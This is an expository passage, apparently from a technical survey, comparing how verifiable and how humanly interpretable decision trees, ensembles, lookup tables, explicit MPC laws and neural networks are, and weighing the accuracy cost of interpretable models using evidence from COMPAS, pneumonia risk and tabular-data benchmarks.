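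A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. In the example above, the closing speed of 12 m/s is a sufficient reason for braking. The minimum change is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to alter the decision. Here it is one, because at 7 m/s and 30 m the controller would not brake. This measure does not account for how much each input changes.

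*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to ensembles. The table combines its results with those of Barceló and colleagues. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold.

| Question | One tree | One linear model | Ensemble of trees | ReLU network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
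| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | hard | hard |
| What is the minimum change? | fast | fast | hard | hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | hard | fast | very hard | very hard |
| If some inputs stay fixed, how often does the output stay the same? | fast | very hard | very hard | very hard |

"Fast" means polynomial time, and "hard" means NP-complete or equally difficult. "Very hard" problems would probably remain intractable even for a computer that could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

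Sufficient reasons are easy to check in a single tree because a program can go through the leaves one by one. To confirm that a speed of 12 m/s is a sufficient reason to brake, the program finds the two leaves reachable at that speed and checks that both are "brake". Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder because the program may have to compare many sets of inputs.

Bassan and colleagues prove that all these questions remain intractable for large ensembles even when every tree has a fixed, small size. As in verification, a large ensemble of small trees can encode an NP-complete problem.

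Limiting the number of trees makes an ensemble easier to analyze. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves, far fewer than 100 trees with four leaves each can have. For any fixed number of trees, a program can answer every question in the table in polynomial time except the one about the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard even for one tree. The program can still find a sufficient reason from which no input can be dropped, although a smaller one may exist.

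Two linear models can be hard to analyse together, even when each is easy to analyse separately. Suppose each input is a switch that adds a fixed number of points when it is on. One model answers "yes" if the total is at least 16, and the other if it is at most 16, so both answer "yes" only when the total is exactly 16. Finding such an input means choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact total, which is the same problem that makes boosted trees hard to verify when shifts share a budget.

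Bassan and colleagues advise developers to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones if they want explanations. This reduces computation but lengthens the path a person has to read in each tree.

The complexity approach measures something closer to verifiability than to human understanding. To confirm that a set of input values is a sufficient reason for an output, a program has to prove that the output stays the same for every value of the remaining inputs, which is a verification problem. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability.

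### Experiments with people

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues had 1,000 people run models by hand. Each participant worked through a tree, a logistic regression (a type of linear model) and a network with three hidden ReLU units. The models had two to five inputs with no real-world meaning. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and the other models as sums to fill in step by step. They then predicted the output after a small change to one input. The results cover the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

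| Correct answers | Tree | Logistic regression | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

People's predictions for the network after a change were no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing on each question. Participants did best with trees but still got almost a quarter of the answers wrong.

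Slack and colleagues also counted the elementary operations each model needed. In one tree, a path with five tests took 17 operations and a path with ten took 32. Participants were less accurate on trees that needed more operations. They consistently failed on the largest networks, and some spent over half an hour on one. The researchers suggest that people may struggle above about 100 operations. They did not test trees that needed as many operations as those networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a deep tree is harder to follow than a small network.

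In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied the effect of tree size more closely. Their trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds. The 69 respondents were computing students, researchers and university staff, and 52 of them completed all 98 questions.

| Task | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Classify an animal | 97.6% |
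| Work out which properties would have to change, stay the same or not matter for the animal to fall into another class | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a general statement about a class | 96.0% |
| Find an unusual property within a class | 72.8% |

The second task resembles finding a minimum change and a sufficient reason. A computer can do this quickly for a single tree, but people got about one answer in eight wrong. In the third task, people verified a small specification by hand and got about one answer in 25 wrong. That error rate is far too high for a safety-critical property, even though no tree had more than 11 leaves.

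How hard a question was to answer depended most on how deep in the tree the respondent had to look. In the classification task, a deeper leaf significantly increased the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and the perceived difficulty in 16. It did not affect accuracy, which was close to perfect. When respondents rated whole trees, the number of leaves mattered most. Across 11 trees, its correlation with the average difficulty rating was 0.97, compared with 0.57 for the tree's depth. These results fit Lipton's distinction between the length of one path and the size of the whole tree.

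Experience and labelling also mattered. Data-mining experts got 96 per cent of the second task right, and students got 83 per cent. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents rated a tree with meaningful names as more comprehensible than the same tree with meaningless ones, by an average of 1.54. Their preference for four leaves over ten was only slightly stronger, at 1.92.

People without technical training can find even tiny trees difficult. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a study of how to explain AI to ordinary users, several participants disliked a tree with two features and two layers. One said it looked like a program, and another said it would be hard to explain to family.

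People's preference for an explanation is also a poor guide to how well they understand it. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes an experiment in which 231 people predicted an agent's actions from different explanations. Those given a tree predicted more actions correctly than those given text, yet participants rated an edited version of the text as more useful than the tree. Among people with little computing experience, the edited text also led to better predictions.

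Developers can directly measure how well people understand a decision tree and use that to choose one. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) used trees to teach people to recognise cases that needed further tests for cancer. How well people understood a tree varied with its characteristics. The researchers then trained a model to predict comprehension and used it to select trees for Crohn's disease, which significantly improved people's understanding and classifications.

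### How large a transparent model can be

The experiments support calling a whole tree transparent if it has up to about 11 leaves and meaningful labels, and its readers have some technical training. The toy braking tree and dtControl's six-leaf cart-pole tree are within this range. The evidence for following a single decision extends to paths of about ten tests, though untrained readers had a substantial error rate.

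Nobody in these experiments read a tree with hundreds of leaves. Ringer and Tokic judge from the number of leaves that trees copied from neural networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably, and they say that user studies are still needed. An engineer could probably follow a single decision in such a tree, but the evidence does not show that the whole tree is transparent.

The experiments did not include ensembles either, but the operation counts allow a rough estimate of the work. At the rate Slack and colleagues measured, a path with six tests takes about 20 operations. Five such trees would reach 100 operations, and 100 trees would take 2,000, before adding up the scores. The threshold of 100 operations came from networks, which require more arithmetic, so people might manage a few more than five trees. Even so, a person could hardly follow one decision of a 100-tree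 ensemble by hand, let alone understand the whole model.

### When verifiability and transparency come apart

Among models of the same type, smaller ones are often easier to read and verify. Kohler and colleagues found that verification time rose exponentially with the size of their small networks. But they object to comparing the interpretability of trees and networks by verification time, as Bastani and colleagues did with VIPER, because the two kinds of model need different verification software.

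A model can be easy to verify but hard for a person to follow. Calzavara and colleagues' large-spread ensembles can be checked for robustness in polynomial time, but a person would have to work through 101 trees to follow one decision. Verifiers prove or disprove the standard properties of the ACAS Xu networks in seconds, but nobody can interpret the networks by reading their weights.

Closed-loop properties can be hard to verify even when a tree is easy to read. The cart-pole tree has only one test and two leaves, but Bastani and colleagues' proof that it keeps the pole up covers only the first ten time steps. A reader can see from the tree which way the cart will move in each state, but can't tell from that whether the pole will still be standing 200 steps later.

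## How the number of inputs limits tables and trees

The toy braking rule has two inputs, cart-pole has four and the ACAS Xu turn table has seven. Tables and trees are practical for such controllers partly because there are so few inputs. Each extra input multiplies the number of entries in a table, and often the number of leaves in a tree.

### The size of a table

A table with *k* values for each of *d* inputs has *k*ᵈ entries. With 20 values per input, it grows as follows:

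| Inputs | Entries | Memory for best actions (1 byte each) | Memory for five scores (4 bytes each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8,000 | 8 KB | 160 KB |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 3.2 MB | 64 MB |
| 10 | 10.24 trillion | 10 TB | 205 TB |

A program that reads a billion entries per second could check an open-loop property of the ten-input table in under three hours, but no flight computer could store the table. Making the grid finer by doubling the number of values per input multiplies the number of entries by 8 for three inputs and by 1,024 for ten.

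Adding two inputs can make a collision avoidance table thousands of times larger. The HCAS table keeps both aircraft's speeds fixed, and each of its 40 partitions has 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, or 53,792 points. The full ACAS Xu standard lets both speeds vary. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* estimates that a similarly spaced grid for that standard would have about 1.2 billion points per partition, some 22,000 times as many. About 150 values for each speed would account for the whole increase.

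For vertical advice, VCAS and the full ACAS Xa standard use the same four main inputs, and the estimate rises only by a factor of 32, from 4.05 million points per partition to about 130 million.

At five scores per point, 1.2 billion points take up 24 GB, and 40 such partitions would need 960 GB. Storing only the best action at each point, in three bits, reduces the total to 18 GB, still far more than the 512 MB of a current flight computer. The ACAS Xu turn table that Julian and colleagues compressed is smaller because it uses a much coarser grid, with about 120 million states in all.

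### Why trees need so many leaves for a slanted boundary

A tree with many inputs can be small if most of them don't affect the decision. The heating controller that dtControl simplified tests only two of ten room temperatures. Trees do much worse when the decision depends on a sum or difference of several inputs.

Above 5 m/s, the toy braking network brakes if the gap is less than twice the closing speed, so its boundary is a slanted line. A tree that tests one input at a time has to approximate this line with a staircase, by cutting the speed range into strips and using one distance threshold in each. Across a strip 1 m/s wide, the true boundary rises by 2 m, so a threshold halfway up is wrong by at most 1 m. Covering speeds from 5 to 20 m/s takes 15 such strips, each with one leaf for "brake" and one for "carry on", or 30 leaves in total. Reducing the error to 10 cm takes 300 leaves, whereas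 the network represents the boundary exactly with two units.

If the tree must never brake later than the network, each threshold has to be at the top of its strip. The tree then brakes up to twice as far from the true boundary, or needs twice as many leaves for the same accuracy.

The same calculation works for any number of inputs. Suppose two inputs *x* and *y* each run from 0 to 1 and the boundary is *x* + *y* = 1. A strip of width *w* has an error of *w*/2, so strips can be at most 2ε wide if the error is to stay within ε. That takes 1/(2ε) strips with two leaves each, or 1/ε leaves in total.

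With *d* inputs, the strips become columns. Each column covers a small range of the first *d* − 1 inputs and has one threshold on the last input. If the boundary depends on the sum of all the inputs, its height within a column changes by the total of the column's *d* − 1 widths. Each width can therefore be at most 2ε/(*d* − 1), and the number of leaves grows roughly as

(1/ε)ᵈ⁻¹

For an error ε of 5 per cent of one input's range, the tree has about 400 leaves with three inputs, 160,000 with five and 500 billion with ten. The exact figures also include a factor that grows with the number of inputs. Rearranging the cuts doesn't help much, because a leaf can follow the boundary only over a patch where the other inputs change by about 2ε in total. Replacing a table that has 20 values per input with a tree reduces the size about as much as removing one input from the table.

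Ensembles handle a plain sum far better. A developer can give each of the ten inputs its own tree with 100 leaves, which approximates that input with a staircase, and add up the results. Each staircase is off by at most 0.005, so the total error is at most 0.05 with only 1,000 leaves. Such an ensemble is also easy to verify, because each tree tests a different input. But if the effect of one input depends on another, each tree has to test several inputs. The number of inputs then appears as an exponent in the bound that Chen and colleagues proved on the running time of exact verification.

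### Explicit model predictive control

Control engineers face a similar problem with model predictive control (MPC). At each step, a computer uses a model of the system to plan several steps ahead, then carries out only the first action. The plan keeps the system within set limits, such as a maximum speed or force. Calculating the plan can take too long if the processor is cheap or the system moves fast.

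In explicit model predictive control (MPC), engineers calculate the best action for every state in advance. This works for systems with a linear model, linear limits and a quadratic cost. The possible states divide into regions with flat sides, and in each region a linear formula gives the best action. The controller only has to find the right region and apply its formula. These regions and formulas form a lookup table with slanted cells, which gives the exact MPC action for every state.

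Each region corresponds to one set of limits that the plan reaches. With *m* limits there can be up to 2ᵐ such sets, much as a ReLU network with *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ cases. Each additional planning step adds limits, and so does each additional state with its own limit.

*Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* (Karg and Lucia, 2018) compared stored control laws with small ReLU networks trained to imitate them. Both test systems had four states.

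| | Two masses joined by springs | Pendulum on a cart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning steps | 7 | 10 |
| Regions in the stored law | 2,317 | 1,638 |
| Memory for the stored law | 692 kB | 445 kB |
| Memory for the network | 1.9 kB | 4.8 kB |
| Extra time to settle with the network | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Safe starting states, compared with the stored law | 97.7% | 95.1% |

The first system has 70 limits over the seven planning steps, not counting those on its final state. These limits could in principle produce about 10²¹ regions, but only 2,317 occur. The number that occur is hard to predict. In *Fixed Complexity Explicit Model Predictive Control*, Jones and Zeilinger report 11, 39 or 315 regions for one problem with only two states, depending on a single weight in the cost function.

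Karg and Lucia also tried to organise the regions into a search tree, which finds the right region faster. For planning horizons of up to two steps, this saved around 25 per cent of the memory. For three or more steps, they could not compute the tree. The networks ran on a microcontroller with 32 kB of working memory and took less than 4 milliseconds per action.

The networks lacked the exact law's guarantee, and from some starting states they broke limits that the stored law stayed within. Karg and Lucia then tested the networks from a smaller set of starting states. They concluded, with more than 99.9 per cent confidence, that at least 98.5 per cent of runs with the masses and 97 per cent with the pendulum would stay within the limits. They recommend a fallback controller for safety-critical uses.

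Later work has not removed the limit on stored control laws. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) explains that merging regions reduces their number, but it still grows exponentially with the planning horizon and the number of constraints. The paper also warns that a network can be close to the exact law and still violate a hard constraint. *Accounting for Optimal Control in the Sizing of Isolated Hybrid Renewable Energy* (2026) describes stored laws as generally infeasible for larger systems and uses a trained network instead.

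### Camera images

Images are an extreme case. An MNIST picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels. A table of every possible picture would have 256⁷⁸⁴ entries, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. If each pixel could only be black or white, the table would still have about 10²³⁶ entries. A high-definition colour image has more than six million inputs.

A single tree can use only a few pixels for each decision, though it does not have to list every picture as a table does. A tree with 20 tests on every path examines at most 20 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST picture. Ensembles can combine evidence from many more. Chen and colleagues verified an ensemble of 200 boosted trees and proved that, for 78 per cent of the MNIST test pictures, its answer was correct and would stay correct if every pixel's brightness changed by up to a fifth of the full range. This took 12.6 seconds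 per picture, compared with about ten minutes for an exact method.

Each of these proofs covers one picture and its close variants, which make up at most one part in 10³¹² of all possible inputs. Most of the remaining inputs are meaningless noise, so a developer doesn't need a proof about all of them. But it is hard to define which inputs are realistic pictures and what the right answer is for each.

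### What each remedy gives up

Engineers can split a problem into smaller ones. At 20 values per input, two tables with five inputs each have 6.4 million entries in total, compared with 10 trillion for one table with all ten inputs. ACAS X does this by scoring each nearby intruder separately. Adding a second intruder's distance, bearing, heading and speed to the same table would multiply its size by 20⁴ = 160,000. However, separate scores cannot account for the possibility that turning away from one intruder may later leave no escape from another.

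*Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (2019) splits the control of a chain of vehicles joined by springs into smaller problems. These have 432 regions in total, which take 287 kB to store. The controller combines their solutions over a limited number of rounds of calculation, so its actions can be worse than those of the full stored law.

Splitting a table can also reduce storage more than it reduces the work of verification. Jeannin and colleagues had to check every combination of points from the two ACAS Xa tables, because the system's advice depends on both.

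Symmetry can remove inputs without making the model less accurate. The positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft on a flat map make eight numbers, but only five matter for avoiding a collision: the distance, the bearing, the relative heading and the two speeds. At 20 values per input, using five inputs makes the table 8,000 times smaller. But the table can't then account for anything tied to a particular place or compass direction, such as a mountain or restricted airspace. Separate rules have to handle those. ACAS X, for example, penalises "descend" close to the ground. Mirror symmetry between left and right only halves the remaining table, and it rules out any general preference for one side, such as a convention that both aircraft turn right when they meet head-on.

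An uneven grid has closely spaced values only where small differences matter. HCAS distances are 25 ft apart at close range and 8,000 ft apart beyond 40,000 ft, with an extra value at 510 ft, just outside the 500 ft collision zone. This grid has 32 values, while one spaced at 25 ft throughout would have 2,241. The designers have to know in advance where precision matters. Rounding can also change a distant intruder's distance by up to 4,000 ft. An uneven grid reduces *k* but leaves the exponent *d* unchanged, so the table still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

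Tilted splits let a tree test a weighted sum of inputs, such as "distance minus twice the speed is below zero". One such test can replace a staircase of single-input tests, but the tree loses the box-shaped regions that make it easy to check. The tests are also harder to read, and Kinská and colleagues point out that how well people understand a tree depends on the complexity of its tests as well as its size.

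Curved boundaries still need many tilted pieces. A flat piece of width *w* deviates from a smooth curve by an amount proportional to *w*², so keeping the deviation below ε with *d* inputs takes roughly (1/ε)⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ᐟ² pieces. Tilting the pieces halves the exponent, but their number still grows exponentially with *d*. Explicit MPC already uses tilted regions, and their number also grows exponentially.

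Of these remedies, only a learned front end makes a table or tree practical for camera images. A neural network reduces the image to a few quantities, such as the distance and closing speed of the car ahead, and a small table maps these to an action. *Fast Explicit Machine Learning-Based Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Processes* (2024) suggests using feature extraction in a similar way for explicit MPC, to reduce the number of states and therefore the number of regions.

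The proof then covers only how the table responds to the network's estimates, so a wrong estimate can make the system break the rule, just as a faulty sensor can. The designer can add a margin. For example, a table that brakes at every reported distance under 13 m still meets the 10 m rule if the network is wrong by up to 3 m. But someone has to show that the network's error never exceeds 3 m for any image the camera might produce. That is as hard to specify and prove as before, so the system still has an unverified part, which is now the front end.

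### Networks also become harder to check

A neural network avoids the storage problem because extra inputs add relatively few weights, but an exact proof about it can still become exponentially harder as inputs are added. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 units divides its input space into at most 5,051 linear regions with two inputs, 79 million with five and 19 trillion with ten. For *n* units and *d* inputs, the maximum grows roughly as *n*ᵈ, the same form as the size of a table. Further hidden layers increase the exponent.

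*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that going through all these regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that every algorithm for certain logic puzzles takes exponential time in the worst case. The exponent in the running time must therefore grow with the number of inputs, even for a network with a single hidden layer. With only one input, a table is just a short list, but verifying a network is still NP-hard if the number of layers can grow without limit.

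Many practical queries, such as the standard ones about the five-input ACAS Xu networks, are much easier than the worst case. Verifiers can also prove properties of some image classifiers with hundreds or thousands of inputs, because a small change to one picture leaves most units in the same state. They can't rely on this when a property covers the whole input range.

Developers can also seek a guarantee by training the network on a dense set of samples, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, did this for a simulated chemical reactor with four states. They first designed an MPC law that stays safe even if its output is off by up to 0.05, a tenth of its range. They then trained a network to match the law to within 0.01 at every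 sample.

The error between samples depends on how steep the two functions are. The MPC law's output changes by at most about 3.15 times as much as the state, and the network's output by at most 3.5 times. If every state has a sample within 0.006, the error is therefore at most 0.01 + (3.15 + 3.5) × 0.006 = 0.05. Covering the reactor's states this densely took 6,417,883 samples. The network has three layers of 32 units and only about 2,300 parameters, which occupy 9 KB. It calculates an action 35 times faster than the original controller.

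Each additional state would multiply the number of samples by about 67, so with six states the method would need roughly 28 billion. The original controller took 21 milliseconds per sample on the researchers' laptop. At that speed, calculating the correct actions would take almost 19 years.

Even with four state variables, the guarantee depends on an estimate of how steep the MPC law is. Alsmeier and colleagues measured the steepness at 10,000 points, so the law could be steeper somewhere in between. The law can also change abruptly between regions, so a nearby sample helps only if it lies in the same smooth region as the state in question, which dense sampling alone does not ensure. The network stayed within its error limit in all 16,000 simulated decisions, but this does not prove that it would do so for every state.

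## How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

Replacing a neural network with a simpler model may reduce accuracy. Most of the evidence on the size of this loss comes from models that help people decide who gets a loan, bail or a hospital bed. The best-known argument that the loss is usually small for such decisions is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

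### Rudin's argument

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Her argument has three steps:

1. Developers often explain a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. The imitation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one could simply replace the black box.
2. When the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or debt, simple models are often as accurate as complicated ones.
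3. For high-stakes decisions, developers should therefore use an interpretable model wherever one does as well.

An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one decision in ten. Even an explanation that always agrees can mislead, because it may use different inputs from the black box. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica imitated the score with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

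This objection applies to explanations that approximate the model, but not to sufficient reasons (input values that guarantee a decision), because a program proves those from the model itself.

Rudin draws on her own work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data. She concludes that interpretability can increase accuracy, because developers can see what to fix.

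Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin's statement for the US Senate, allows exceptions for models that are always right and for outputs that people can easily check.

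### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin explains the second step by arguing that a dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. She calls them the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

Many models are about equally accurate when outcomes are uncertain and data are limited. Suppose two models predict rearrest for 1,000 people, and one is right 65 per cent of the time and the other 66 per cent. The margin of error on each figure is about three percentage points, so there is little reason to prefer either model based on these data. A developer can choose the simpler one without a measurable loss of accuracy.

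This makes a simple model likely but does not guarantee one. In 2018, Rudin presented the idea as a theory still to be confirmed, based on evidence that very different algorithms often perform similarly. Her Senate statement refers to newer mathematical proofs of why interpretable models can be accurate when data are uncertain.

Finding the simple model can also be hard. One method searches for the model *f* with the lowest value of

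share of training cases that *f* gets wrong + λ × size of *f*

The size might be the number of leaves in a tree, and λ is the accuracy a developer will give up to remove one leaf. With λ = 0.01, a tree with five leaves and a 34 per cent error rate scores 0.39. A tree with eight leaves and a 32 per cent error rate scores 0.40, so the smaller tree is preferred because its score is lower. Finding the best model is computationally hard in general, though specialised programs can solve some practical cases in minutes.

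The argument is weaker for a controller that must copy a table. The ACAS Xu table gives one best advisory for every state, with no noise, so only one set of advisories matches it exactly. A controller has something like a Rashomon set when several actions are acceptable in the same state. Choosing among those actions let dtControl produce much smaller trees.

### A three-rule list and the COMPAS score

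COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

- male and aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- of any age with more than three prior offences

Rudin describes a rule list that predicts arrest for people who meet its conditions and no arrest for everyone else. She reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of false positives and false negatives on the Broward County data. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found a similar result with a linear model that used only age and number of previous convictions. It was right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for COMPAS.

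A model with fewer inputs can also be more reliable in use. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

However, COMPAS is a weak test of whether complicated models are more accurate. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that courts gain no accuracy from its secrecy or its long questionnaire. Modern machine learning is a better test, and in studies Rudin cites, it did not beat the short list by much. All these models are wrong about a third of the time, which suggests that the available records contain little information about who will be arrested.

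### Additive models for pneumonia risk

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

A doctor can plot *f*₁, the model's curve for age, to see how age affects the predicted risk, whatever the other inputs are. If each curve is stored as a step function, the model is a set of small one-input lookup tables. Like an ensemble of one-test trees, it is easy to verify when each input can vary independently. Some versions include terms for pairs of inputs, which improve accuracy but can make verification hard.

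Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used additive models in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* to predict which of about 14,000 pneumonia patients would die. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The additive model with pairwise interactions scored 0.858, a random forest 0.846 and logistic regression 0.843, so the interpretable additive model was no less accurate than the random forest.

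Researchers in the 1990s found that a neural network predicted pneumonia deaths best, but they decided not to use it on patients because a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger.

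Testing on past records would not have exposed the fault, because patients with asthma did die less often in those records. Correcting the model could lower its measured accuracy. A doctor can see the asthma term in an additive model and change it, whereas a neural network may have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

### Comparisons across many datasets

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early comparison by the statistician David Hand, in which simple models often had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complicated ones. This result supports starting with a simple model, but even a loss of less than 10 per cent may matter in a safety-critical system.

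The loss also depends on which interpretable model the developer chooses. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a number, an additive model called the explainable boosting machine (EBM) ranked first, and single decision trees were in the lowest of three groups. When the task was to choose between two classes, EBM had a slight lead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The study didn't compare these methods with black boxes such as boosted trees, so it can't show how much accuracy the interpretable methods give up.

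*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) makes that comparison on 40 datasets. On the 24 real-world ones, EBM had an average AUC of 0.908 and LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, had 0.909. But EBM needed an average of 2,278 components, such as entries in its lookup tables. Models with about 94 to 140 components were 0.006 to 0.014 AUC behind the leading methods across all 40 datasets. An additive model can therefore be about as accurate as boosted trees and still be too large for a person to read in full.

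*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models do worse when the effect of one input depends on several others. One remedy is to let each input's curve change with a few conditions on the other inputs. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tests such a model, which matched or beat the boosted-tree program XGBoost on six of ten classification datasets and did worse on the other four.

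### Networks pretrained on tables

When Rudin wrote her article, boosted trees were usually the most accurate models for data in tables. Since then, researchers have trained neural networks on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. A developer gives such a network a table of examples with known answers and a new case, and the network predicts the answer for that case without further training.

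*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuing comparison of models on 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. It tries 200 random settings for most models, and EBM's developers supplied the range of settings for EBM. Poor tuning, which Rudin blames for many apparent advantages of complicated models, is therefore unlikely to explain EBM's results.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a recent version of the leaderboard with 99 entries. The table below shows how much lower, on average, the best error on each dataset was than the listed model's error. A smaller gap is better. The linear model's classification figure is calculated from its averages for regression and for all 51 datasets.

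| Model | Type | Classification gap (38 datasets) | Regression gap (13 datasets) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | interpretable | 33% | 39% |
| EBM | interpretable | 23% | 17% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 19% | 10% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | pretrained network | 9% | 3% |
| LimiX-2 | pretrained network | 4% | 1% |

(The first three models are tuned. The pretrained networks use their default settings.)

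If the best entry on a classification dataset had an AUC of 0.90, these average gaps would put LimiX-2 at about 0.896, CatBoost at 0.876, EBM at 0.871 and the linear model at 0.850. EBM, an additive model, would give up half a point to CatBoost's boosted trees but two and a half points to LimiX-2, the pretrained network.

The leaderboard also uses the Elo system from chess to rate models by how often they beat each other. By those ratings, CatBoost should beat EBM on about two-thirds of classification datasets and nine-tenths of regression datasets. The classification margin is small on average, so Rudin's claim of little difference holds fairly well for additive models and boosted trees on classification, but not for regression or for the newest pretrained networks. The leaderboard has no single decision trees or short rule lists, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the most readable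 models would lose.

The pretrained networks' lead also depends on the data. TabArena splits each dataset at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. *Beyond IID* (2026) adds harder tests, such as predicting for a hospital or country that was not in the training data. Across 142 datasets, pretrained networks did best on small tables, but boosted trees and conventional networks did better when the test cases came from new groups or the table had more than 100,000 rows.

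The evidence on large tables conflicts. In *TabPFN-3*, Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026) report that their pretrained network beats boosted trees on tables of up to a million rows. *Beyond IID* found that the same network fell far behind on the study's 22 largest datasets. The choice of datasets may explain the disagreement, since the TabPFN-3 result covers tables with up to 200 inputs and some of the large tables in *Beyond IID* have several hundred. Rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain it, because the two studies share some researchers.

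Lending is one of the fields where Rudin wants interpretable models to be the standard choice. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets to see how well they predicted loan defaults, then varied the number of loans and the share of borrowers who defaulted.

| | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
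| AUC with 750 loans | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| AUC when 15% of borrowers default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| AUC when 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |
| Average error in the predicted default rate | 0.08 points too low | 1.27 points too high | 1.42 points too low |

TabPFN-3 was best at ranking borrowers by risk. Logistic regression was almost seven AUC points behind it at the highest default rate, a substantial loss for an interpretable model. But TabPFN-3 underestimated the overall default rate on all 14 datasets. For a bank with 100,000 loans, an error of 1.42 percentage points means 1,420 unexpected defaults. Baesens and colleagues note that banks can correct such errors in a separate step, but logistic regression hardly needed this correction.

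CatBoost's lead over logistic regression disappeared when defaults became very rare. CatBoost then had few defaults to learn from, and a flexible model can easily fit features that those few examples share by chance. Models may therefore rank differently on rare outcomes than on common ones.

### Images and other raw data

Rudin limits her claim about simple models to data with meaningful inputs. A pixel means little by itself, and she accepts that deep networks are much more accurate on images and sound. For these, she recommends networks whose reasoning people can follow. One such network compares parts of a bird picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical sparrow, then adds up the similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

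Such a network can be interpretable without being easy to verify. A person can judge whether two heads look alike, but a deep network still calculates the similarity, and proving how that calculation behaves is as hard as it is for an ordinary deep network. Image models designed for exact checking, such as Benamira and colleagues' truth-table networks, lose much more accuracy.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

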